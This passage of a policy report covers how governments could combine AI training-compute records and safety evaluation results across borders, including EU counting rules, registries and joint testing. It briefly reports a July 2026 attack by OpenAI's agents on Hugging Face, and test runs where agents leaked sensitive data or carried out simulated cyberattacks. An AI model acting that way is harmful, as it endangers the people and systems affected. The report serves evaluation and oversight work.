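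Unlike discarded samples, discarded runs needn't count toward the EU total. Developers can leave out exploratory research and failed experiments in generating synthetic data if their only benefit is what people learn from them. For the developer described earlier, which abandoned part of a run and went back to a checkpoint, the EU total would probably be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the cloud provider's logs would show 1.3 × 10²⁶. The guidelines also exclude evaluations and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

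The EU rules also count training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the operations that directly contribute to changing the parameters. When a developer is assessing whether a model has systemic risk, the count also includes other compute, such as that used to generate synthetic data. A figure from a smaller model's file may therefore need recalculating before anyone adds it to another figure.

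Governments are unlikely to agree soon on a single rule for what to count, and they may not need one. If the joint record keeps every stage as a separate entry, labelled as pre-training, fine-tuning, data generation or abandoned work, each government can add up the entries that count under its own law. A record with only totals would be much less useful, because nobody could recalculate them if the law changed.

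### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the EU guidelines, the legal status of the training in country B depends on who carried it out. If the firm there is a subsidiary acting for its parent, its work counts as the provider's own, so there is still one model and one provider.

If B's firm is independent, it becomes the provider of a modified model when it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. B's firm used 5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁵ (a third of 6.2 × 10²⁵), so it would have to notify the European Commission. The notification would have to give the amount of compute that triggered the duty, which here appears to be B's own 5 × 10²⁵ and not the combined total. The firm's technical documentation only has to cover the modification, according to the Commission's questions and answers. An official would therefore need the link to country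 A's record to learn that the model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm that used 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model from country A would exceed this lower threshold but not the one based on the original compute. Access to the joint record could therefore free some firms from the duty to notify.

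Three independent firms could each add 30 per cent of the original compute, one after another, and bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ without any of them becoming a provider under the one-third test. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It calls the test indicative, so a smaller modification that significantly changed the model's capabilities might still count. For fine-tuning through a developer's online service, the Commission suggests that control of the parameters may be important in deciding who made the modification.

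### Converting units

A chip's speed depends on the kind of number it processes. The 9.9 × 10¹⁴ in the example is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the zeros. If country A's regulator took the higher figure from the data sheet and still assumed 40 per cent utilisation, it would record 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a run that used half as much.

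Peak speed also roughly doubles when the chip works with 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision, so developers can't discount 8-bit ones. But a hardware estimate is correct only if it uses the peak speed for the precision the model was trained in, so the form should ask for that precision. California's threshold also covers integer operations, which a form asking only for floating-point operations could miss.

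Memory-saving methods cause another discrepancy. During the forward pass, the chips produce intermediate results, called activations, which they need again in the backward pass. To save memory, a developer can discard the activations and recalculate them later. Doing this throughout the model raises the operations per parameter for each token from six to about eight, so a count from the hardware would be a third higher than one from parameters and tokens. The European Commission lets developers leave out these repeated operations, so someone comparing a cloud log with a developer's filing first has to subtract them from the log's total.

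If a cluster contains several types of chip, the Commission's method uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

### Removing duplicates

Suppose the developer and the cloud provider both report the run in country A. Adding their reports together counts the run twice, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for A alone and about 1.7 × 10²⁶ for the model. The mistake over peak speed also produced 1.2 × 10²⁶, so an official who saw only that figure couldn't tell which error had caused it.

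Duplicate records of a training run rarely match exactly. The cloud provider might report 92 days because the developer reserved the chips two days before training began, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same share of peak performance. The developer might report 400 billion parameters and 25.7 trillion tokens, which gives 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A program that removed only identical entries would keep both records. If the records share a run number, officials can easily match them. Otherwise, they have to compare the developer, site, dates and number of chips, and ask the firms about cases that remain unclear.

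They could also make the opposite mistake and treat two real runs as one, because a developer may well train two similar models at the same site in the same quarter. The site's chip capacity offers a partial check. Two runs of this size at the same time would need 40,000 chips, so if the site has only 20,000, the two reports probably describe one run.

Officials should keep both reports of a duplicated run under a single entry, counting one figure toward the total and using the other to check it. In the example, 6.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.3 × 10²⁵ are close enough to support each other.

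Merging models can cause compute to be counted twice, even if each model was reported only once. The European Commission requires a developer that combines the parameters of several models to include the compute used to train them. Suppose two models share a base that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and each then received another 1 × 10²⁵. Each has a correct total of 5 × 10²⁵, and adding these gives 10²⁶ for the merged model. But the base was trained only once, so the true figure is 6 × 10²⁵. Governments could detect this error only if the records showed which model each version was trained from.

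### Recording uncertainty and later training

In its guidelines, the Commission already asks developers for two useful fields when they notify it of a model. These are the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a description of how the developer estimated it, including any approximations.

When officials add two estimates, they also have to combine the uncertainties. If both figures in the example could be wrong in the same direction by the 30 per cent that the Commission allows, the model's total lies between 0.78 and 1.45 × 10²⁶. Independent errors would partly cancel, and the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

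√(1.85² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.4, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP

This narrows the range to between about 0.88 and 1.35 × 10²⁶. The wider range is safer here because a parent and its subsidiary probably use the same software and make the same assumptions. Both ranges include the threshold of 10²⁶. The record should say that the model is probably above it, and officials who need more certainty could ask for the chips' measured speed instead of relying on an assumed share of peak.

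Regulators should record further training as a new entry and leave the earlier ones unchanged. If country B's regulator replaced 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 1.1 × 10²⁶, an investigator could no longer see how much compute had gone into the version that testers examined before the update. EU providers whose first estimate falls below 10²⁵ FLOP must keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life in case later training takes the total over that threshold. Other governments would learn of such a change only if someone updated the joint record.

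To limit paperwork, McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers group versions into families. Developers would submit a complete new entry only when a version exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20 per cent in parameters, compute or training data, or passed a set level in a test of dangerous capabilities. For smaller changes, they would report only the new version's name. They would check every entry twice a year, and start a new family for any model released more than two years after the first registration.

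In the example, version 2 has about 80 per cent more compute than version 1, so it would need a full entry. The rule is weaker against gradual change, because if each version is compared only with the one before, a developer could double the compute in five steps of 15 per cent without filing a new full entry. Comparing each version with the last full entry would prevent this.

### Proposals for model registries

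*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predates most of the laws that now apply to frontier models. It called for national registries covering models slightly more capable than GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government in confidence, but would not hand over the parameters or the data files. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

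*AI Model Registries*, which Hadfield co-wrote, turned this into a detailed design. Besides the company information, the proposed fields are:

- parameters, training compute, and the amount, type and source of training data
- a general description of the architecture and hardware
- security measures, and how far the model is open
- the model's functions, test results and monitoring after release.

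A model would qualify if it reached 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters. Models for dangerous fields such as biological weapons would qualify at 10²³ FLOP. The general thresholds were chosen to exclude every model released before 2024.

McKernon and colleagues recommend that governments run the registry themselves and keep it "pragmatically confidential". Much of the company information is already public, so it carries little risk, but they would protect more sensitive information such as detailed finances and client lists. They also argue for collecting as little as possible, because collecting trade secrets would provoke more resistance and make a leak more damaging. National registries would follow common standards, and one country could accept a registration made in another.

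Developers would register before public release. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before then, for instance if someone steals it, but think earlier registration would need far more government capacity. This would leave a serious gap in a joint record, because Country A's regulator would hear nothing about version 1 if the developer never released it, and might learn about the first 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP only when version 2 came out.

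Governments have adopted parts of these proposals. The EU's arrangement for models with systemic risk is quite close to the Carnegie design, with a confidential notification and a short public list. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their plan with a draft of the AI Act that would have put details of such models in a public database. The final Act's public database instead covers AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the obligations for those uses now start in December 2027, and providers that claim an exemption from the high-risk category must also register. The database entries describe uses of AI and wouldn't help anyone add up a model's training compute.

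The revoked US federal order covered several of the other proposed fields. None of the laws described so far requires customers to check that a model is registered, groups model versions into families, or accepts registration in another country in place of domestic registration. China requires providers to file generative AI services before launch, which has some of the effect of a ban on unregistered models.

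### Derivatives reporting as a precedent

Financial regulators have already tried to combine records that several countries collected separately. The records covered over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties make privately, outside an exchange, and whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. During the 2008 crisis, regulators couldn't see who owed what to whom under these contracts. In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms should report all of them to databases called trade repositories.

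By September 2014 there were 25 repositories, operating or announced, in 11 jurisdictions, according to the FSB (2014). The FSB, or Financial Stability Board, coordinates the work of national financial authorities. More reporting hadn't produced a global view of the market, because the repositories used different formats and gave access under different rules. A consultation paper, the FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), set out three ways to combine the data:

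| Task | Central storage | Linked storage | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing data | Central body | Repositories, with temporary copies at the centre | Repositories |
| Removing duplicates | Central body | Central body | Each authority that receives data |
| Hiding identities | Central body | Central body | Repositories or their home authorities |
| Delivering data | Central body | Central body | Repositories or their home authorities |

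Under central storage, the repositories regularly send copies of their data to one database. Under linked storage, the data stays in the repositories, and a central index shows where to find each item. The central body retrieves data only when an authority asks for it. Under separate collection, there is no central body, so each authority requests data from every repository and combines the results itself.

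For the model in the example, separate collection would work only if country A's regulator already suspected that country B had a record. An index of developers, versions and runs would show both records, and A's regulator could then ask for the figures. Central storage would make the figures even easier to add up, but a single theft could expose every country's records. Linked storage therefore seems the better starting point for AI, at least for sensitive fields. The index would also need protection, because an entry for an unannounced run would reveal that the run exists.

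The FSB's final report found both central and linked storage "highly preferable" to separate collection, the only option then available. One reason is that if each repository replaces a firm's name with its own code, nobody can tell that two codes refer to the same firm. A central body can match the records before hiding the names. A third government could learn in the same way that an unnamed model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, even though no single record showed it.

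All three options need common identifiers to work well. The FSB wanted one for each firm (the Legal Entity Identifier), one for each trade (the Unique Transaction Identifier) and one for each type of product (the Unique Product Identifier). The trade identifier corresponds to the run number in the AI example. In the EU, both parties report each trade, so an analyst may count it twice if the two reports don't share a number.

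Much of the delay arose because firms had started reporting before these identifiers were complete. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG, 2014), responding to the consultation, listed common product and trade identifiers among the essentials for any option. It also asked for consistent treatment of trades that a firm clears for a client, which can appear in the data as several contracts. The FSB's final *Feasibility Study on Approaches to Aggregate OTC Derivatives Data* (2014) recommended speeding up work on the identifiers and developing any central system at the same time.

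The OTC Space's *Feedback to The FSB on Their Data Aggregation Consultation* quotes an industry body, the FOA, which called it premature to study how to combine the data before the FSB had defined what the combined data would be used for. The objection has some merit for AI too, because a government that only wants to know which models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP needs far fewer fields than one investigating an incident, and would struggle to justify collecting the rest.

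Legal barriers lasted even longer. In its ninth progress report, the FSB said that authorities' problems with accessing, using and combining the data "persist", according to Markets Media, a trade publication. In a later report, the FSB found possible barriers to reporting under domestic rules in 13 jurisdictions. According to Markets Media, Singapore, one of the 13, reported that it was addressing the problem, while South Korea and Mexico, also among them, reported that they were considering action. International guidance on the trade and product identifiers came out in 2017. US rules first required firms to report the product identifier in January 2024, more than fourteen years after the G20 agreement.

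Matching AI training records should be much easier than matching derivatives trades in one way, because regulators would handle perhaps hundreds of large training runs a year rather than millions of trades, and a small staff could resolve many unclear cases by hand. But both parties to a trade know its terms, whereas a cloud provider sees the chips and the developer sees the model. A developer that owns its data centres may be the only party with anything to report. Few governments collect compute figures yet, so governments could still agree on common codes for developers, model versions and runs before each designs its own form.

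## Collecting evaluation results and making them comparable

Common codes for developers and model versions would also let governments collecting test results see which ones concern the same version. Test results are harder to combine than compute figures, though. An official who disagrees with a developer's counting rule can recalculate a FLOP total from the training stages, but can't recalculate a score of 60 per cent on a test of hacking skill unless the testers also recorded how they ran the test.

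### Who holds the results

The US centre, now abbreviated CAISSI, has voluntary agreements to test models from five American developers. It announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The five agreements provide for tests before and after release, some of them in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, according to NIST, so several agencies could hold results for one model.

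By May the centre had published only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations, including the 2024 tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it ran with the UK. White House officials told it to take down the May announcement while the administration completed an executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times. In June, after President Trump had signed the order, they told it to stop publishing assessments. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's.

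The centre still publishes guidance on method. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra help a model gives someone with a task, such as making a weapon. Other governments can therefore learn how the centre thinks testers should measure uplift, but only the US government and the developers see its results for particular models.

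UK AISI has been building its evaluation team since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the team as one of the largest in the world. UK AISI publishes some of its results itself, and developers publish others. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI in their 2026 documentation with finding vulnerabilities.

The EU AI Office receives test results in the model reports that signatories of the Code of Practice send it. Under the AI Act, the office can also evaluate a model itself when a developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance. The code calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. Two developers could both claim to comply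 after giving evaluators very different access, and the AI Office would then have results that differ in reliability.

China isn't a member of the Network, and no single Chinese body does the work of CAISSI or UK AISI. Ministries, private research institutes and state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Laboratory each hold some results. Foreign testers also hold some, because several Chinese developers let anyone download their models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the reports of METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work without supervision. It marks most of them as partnerships with the developer, but METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no company involvement. Such testers don't need permission, but they see only what the developer has released.

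Developers hold more results than anyone else. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* tried to trace every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it. Of the 519 evaluations it could map, 68 per cent (about 350) were run by the developers. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate. A joint record should therefore name both who ran each test and who paid for it.

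System cards also differ in what they report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. The three reports were among the most detailed available, and each contained useful details that the other two lacked. A database combining them would have different empty fields for each model.

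Outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to Charnock and colleagues. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that give more access than most to four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Depending on the assessment, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the terms differ between assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance.

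Publication terms matter as much as access, because they determine which findings anyone else can collect. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are only unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Some arrangements protect publication less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause, which lets a developer leave the arrangement, could allow it to block publication of adverse findings entirely. A joint record containing only published reports would then look more reassuring than the full evidence warrants.

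The same paper describes a more open precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. However, METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers know that context is missing but can't tell which conclusions it would lead them to judge differently.

### What developers do with outside findings

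Governments would have less need to keep evaluation findings if developers always fixed the problems that testers found. The best evidence on whether developers do so is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

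Most of the findings didn't call for a response. The authors classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent).

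The study would count a developer as not responding if it fixed a fault quietly or told only the institute that found it, so that figure isn't the share of problems that developers ignored. The sample also includes only published reports, which leaves out most of the US centre's work. Some of the centre's unpublished findings may well have led to changes, since NIST gives product improvement as one purpose of its agreements with developers. The study does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has dealt with a serious finding.

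Governments' public responses were little better. The paper found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some use in policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action. It compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and checking the fixes.

A joint record could track whether problems are fixed by adding four fields to each adverse finding: the date the testers told the developer, the developer's response, the version that contains the fix, and the result of retesting that version. Without a retest, the record would show only that the developer claimed to have fixed the problem, and an official in another country might assume that the current version still has an old vulnerability.

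### The Network's three joint tests

Government institutes have tried to test the same models together. Their Network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco that November, and took its present name in December 2025. It has published three joint exercises, which were meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

The first was a pilot by the US, UK and Singaporean institutes in October and November 2024. Their experts met weekly and ran public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that the tests were probably too easy to distinguish between leading models. That didn't matter much, since the institutes wanted to know whether they would get the same results as each other.

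All three ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. SQuAD uses an F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gave.

| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Method for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
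| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5% | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 percentage points apart. The institutes then shared code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted its final answer. After they corrected the code, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the US score. A joint record of only the first scores would not have been enough to explain the gap.

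The margins in the table could mislead readers too. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so a score of 94.8 per cent has a standard error of 0.6 points, which matches the UK figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval would be about twice as wide. A reader who took ± 0.6 and ± 0.5 for such intervals would wrongly conclude that the UK and US ranges don't overlap. The form for a joint record should therefore have a field for the kind of margin the testers used.

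On SQuAD, the US institute scored 9.4 points higher than the UK institute because it spent longer improving its prompts, not because either had made an error. The UK score is roughly what the model achieved with simple instructions, and the US score is closer to what it could achieve with help. A government worried about a determined attacker would want the higher score, while a hospital deciding whether its staff could rely on the model might learn more from the lower one.

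Only the US institute ran MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, on language, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members tested two models with downloadable parameters, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. They created 6,000 new translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

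Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. An AI grader decided whether each response was safe, and members then checked the responses in the languages they knew best. The automated scores looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Readers of a record with only the automated scores could therefore have concluded that the safeguards worked about equally well in every language, partly because of the grader's errors. The human check was also limited, since it covered a single run in each language and some languages had few reviewers.

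The UK also led a cybersecurity part, which used Mistral Large. It ran each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public test, ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for 800 attempts in total. It also ran 13,000 prompts from France ten times each. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand and used the same software, Inspect, which made the results quicker to review than in the pilot.

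### Testing agents

The third exercise, held in July 2025 according to Australia's government, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that agents needed a separate exercise because a test that checks only an agent's final answer can miss risks in how it got there. For example, an agent might book a flight as asked but send the customer's passport number to the wrong company in the process. The published list of participants doesn't include the United States.

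Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools, in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* identifies the two agents only as Model A and Model B. In English, about 40 per cent of results passed as safe. Model A's highest pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent, and Model B's about 35 per cent. The rate reached 60 to 70 per cent for a few combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99 per cent in the Network's earlier test of conversations.

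Such a large fall suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, but the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data. The Network treats the comparison as only a rough indication. A joint record would need to give the two sets of scores separate test names so that nobody plots them on one graph as a decline in safety.

Two other models acted as judges. Model C's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases, and Model D's in about 28 per cent. The models were more lenient than the humans for most languages because they missed nuance and inconsistencies.

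Errors on that scale can change the overall result. Suppose that human reviewers pass 40 per cent of an agent's actions and an AI judge disagrees with them on 23 per cent of all the actions. If every disagreement is an action the judge passed and the humans failed, the judge's pass rate will be 63 per cent. If its errors are equally common in both directions, its pass rate will be 40 per cent, the same as the humans', even though nearly a quarter of its verdicts are different. The record should therefore show how often the judge and human reviewers disagreed, and in which direction.

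AI systems also help with less structured reviews. Two METR researchers and a third from another non-profit organisation examined the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones, they had a total of six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. They acknowledged that the agents they used had much worse judgement than human researchers. An investigator in another country would need to know which findings a person had checked.

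The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity part on two more anonymous models, E and F. They began with the same settings: ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) of 0.7. Each institute then changed different settings while keeping the others fixed. Starting from the same settings made it much easier to find out which ones affected the results.

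Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose, while Model E's accuracy hardly changed. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model F tended to stop early, and Model E continued but made little use of the extra tokens. A more capable model might have used them well, so this result is weak evidence about the token limit a 2026 model needs.

The models also ran into bugs in the test environment's virtual machines (simulated computers that run as software) on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. If a model solves 40 tasks out of 100 and bugs affected 40 per cent of its 60 failures, leaving out those 24 tasks raises its score from 40 to 53 per cent. The Network notes that the affected tasks could still be solved by other routes, so leaving them all out might be too generous. Keeping both scores and a list of the affected tasks would let officials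 see how much the result depends on whether those tasks are counted.

### What the Network's guidance settles

The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It advises third-party evaluators and builds on NIST's AI 800-2 guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks and improve elicitation over repeated rounds. It also covers the settings for generating answers, the criteria for scoring them, which logs testers should keep and common ways to find bugs.

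These subjects closely match the causes of disagreement in the joint tests, so the institutes now agree on what testers should pay attention to, though they don't have an agreed set of results. The document is guidance, and no developer or institute has to follow it or send its scores anywhere. Two evaluators could both follow it and still choose different token limits, as long as each had a sound reason.

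Members also published papers on open questions. In one, the Singaporean institute asks how evaluators should test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it. A company might build the same model into a coding tool with internet access and a customer-service chatbot without it, and a finding about one product might not apply to the other. Each entry in the joint record would therefore need a code for the system as well as for the model version.

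Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding details such as dangerous biological data or working jailbreaks. Governments that accept this principle could still disagree about which details are dangerous.

When time, computing power, access or expertise is limited, France's institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where those reveal something. That seems sensible for a small institute, but it makes the absence of a finding harder to interpret, because "no dangerous ability found" means much less after an afternoon of simple prompts than after two months of expert work. The Network plans to work next on further guidance, especially on agents.

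### What must accompany a score

Most of the problems in the joint tests would have been easier to explain if the records had included a few more fields. The table lists the information that should accompany every score in a joint record.

| Field | What to record | How it can change the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact checkpoint and any compression | The developer may have changed the model between two tests |
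| Safeguards | Which were on, reduced or removed | A model may refuse a task that it is able to do |
| Tools | Software, internet access and the program that connects them to the model | An agent can't complete a task without the tools it needs |
| Token budget | Limit for each attempt, and how often the model reached it | A low limit can hide ability |
| Elicitation | Prompts, worked examples, extra training and staff time | Methods differed between the US and UK SQuAD tests, whose scores were 9.4 points apart |
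| Attempts | Number of runs, and how the score combines them | A model that rarely succeeds may still succeed once |
| Scoring | Rules, human reviewers or an AI judge, with any disagreement rate | AI judges were often too lenient |
| Known flaws | Bugs, faulty questions and answers the model may have seen in training | Flaws can push a score up or down |

The first two fields would explain the conflicting cyberattack findings in the three-country example. The hashes would show that the institutes had tested different checkpoints, although a hash on a form doesn't prove that the testers used the file it identifies. The safeguards field would show that only one institute had tested the model with its protections removed.

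According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent now works through a harness, the software that passes it instructions, runs the tools it chooses and returns their output. Two institutes that test the same checkpoint with different harnesses may get different scores, so the record should identify the harness and its version.

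The number of attempts can make the largest difference of all. A model that completes an attack in 30 per cent of its runs has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

One institute could therefore report 30 per cent and another 97 per cent for the same ability. The average is more useful for judging how reliable the model is. The chance of at least one success may matter more if an attacker can try repeatedly without anyone noticing.

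For long tasks, the record should also include any human help and the cost. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but a person had to step in once after it forgot where it had stored some login details. This would be missing from a record that listed only "completed" as the result. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was for building the app. The rest was spent on the agent checking whether Apple had finished its review. Using the total to estimate the cost of AI software development would therefore overstate it by a factor of about 40.

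The paper recommends that testers document interventions and costs, and analyse and release their logs. Logs allow others to rescore a result later, as the institutes did in the pilot. But logs can contain dangerous methods, so some institutes may be willing to share only the fields in the table. The public repository promised in the French-led declaration would probably have to rely on those fields alone.

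### Comparing two checkpoints on a 32-step range

UK AISI has a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which an agent has to complete a 32-step attack. One checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. These results alone don't show that the model's success rate doubled between the two versions, though a joint record could easily report them that way.

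Ten runs are too few to support that claim. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, starts by assuming that the checkpoints are equally good. There were nine successes in 20 runs, and the test asks how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as three and six. There are 167,960 ways to distribute nine successes among 20 runs. In 31,060 of them, the earlier checkpoint gets three or fewer, and in another 31,060 the later one does:

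p = 62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap this large or larger would appear in about 37 per cent of such comparisons. Researchers usually want this figure, the p-value, to be below 5 per cent before they treat a difference as established. With ten runs each and three successes for the earlier checkpoint, the later one would have needed nine successes to meet that threshold.

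With a p-value of 0.37, these 20 runs can't establish that the later checkpoint is better, but they don't show that the two are equally good either. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for the earlier checkpoint and 26 to 88 per cent for the later one, which is compatible with a large improvement, no change or even a small decline. The later checkpoint may well be better, and other tests might show this. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, testers would need almost 50 runs of each checkpoint for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

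Long cyber tests can be expensive, so few institutes may want to run one 100 times. Several institutes could share the work. Suppose that two others each repeated the UK test with ten runs of both checkpoints and got the same results:

| Institutes | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.37 |
| Two | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.11 |
| Three | 9 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 0.04 |

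Together, the three institutes' runs would give reasonable evidence of an improvement, even though no single institute's runs would give strong evidence. This is one of the clearest potential benefits of pooling evaluation results.

The totals are only valid if the institutes ran the same test. Suppose the second institute tested only the earlier checkpoint, with a small token budget, while the third tested only the later one, with a large budget. The combined figures could look the same, but the apparent improvement might come entirely from the extra tokens. Officials should first compare the checkpoints within each institute's results and then combine the differences. This requires a record that keeps each institute's runs separate and includes the settings.

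The record should also include the number of steps each run completed. A run that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 2 both count as failures in these totals, although the first is much more worrying. If the earlier checkpoint usually stopped around step 10 and the later one around step 28, the same 20 runs could be convincing evidence of improvement.

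## Obtaining permission to share across borders

Institutes that want to combine their test runs, as in the cyber range example, need permission to send each other the results. The institute that holds a result often can't give that permission alone, because the developer may have supplied the model in confidence, another agency may have classified the result, or a statute may limit who can read it.

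| Barrier | Records it mostly blocks | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training records, cluster schedules | The developer, or a legislature |
| Testing agreements | Evaluations of unreleased models | The developer and the institute together |
| Classification | Cyber and weapons findings | The government that classified them |
| Public-records laws | Company records sent to a country where people can request them | The recipient's legislature |
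| Export controls | Model parameters, detailed technical data | The exporting government |
| Competition law | Plans and costs that firms share with one another | Competition authorities, or a legislature |
| Limits on use | Compulsory filings | A legislature, or sometimes the developer |

### Trade secrets

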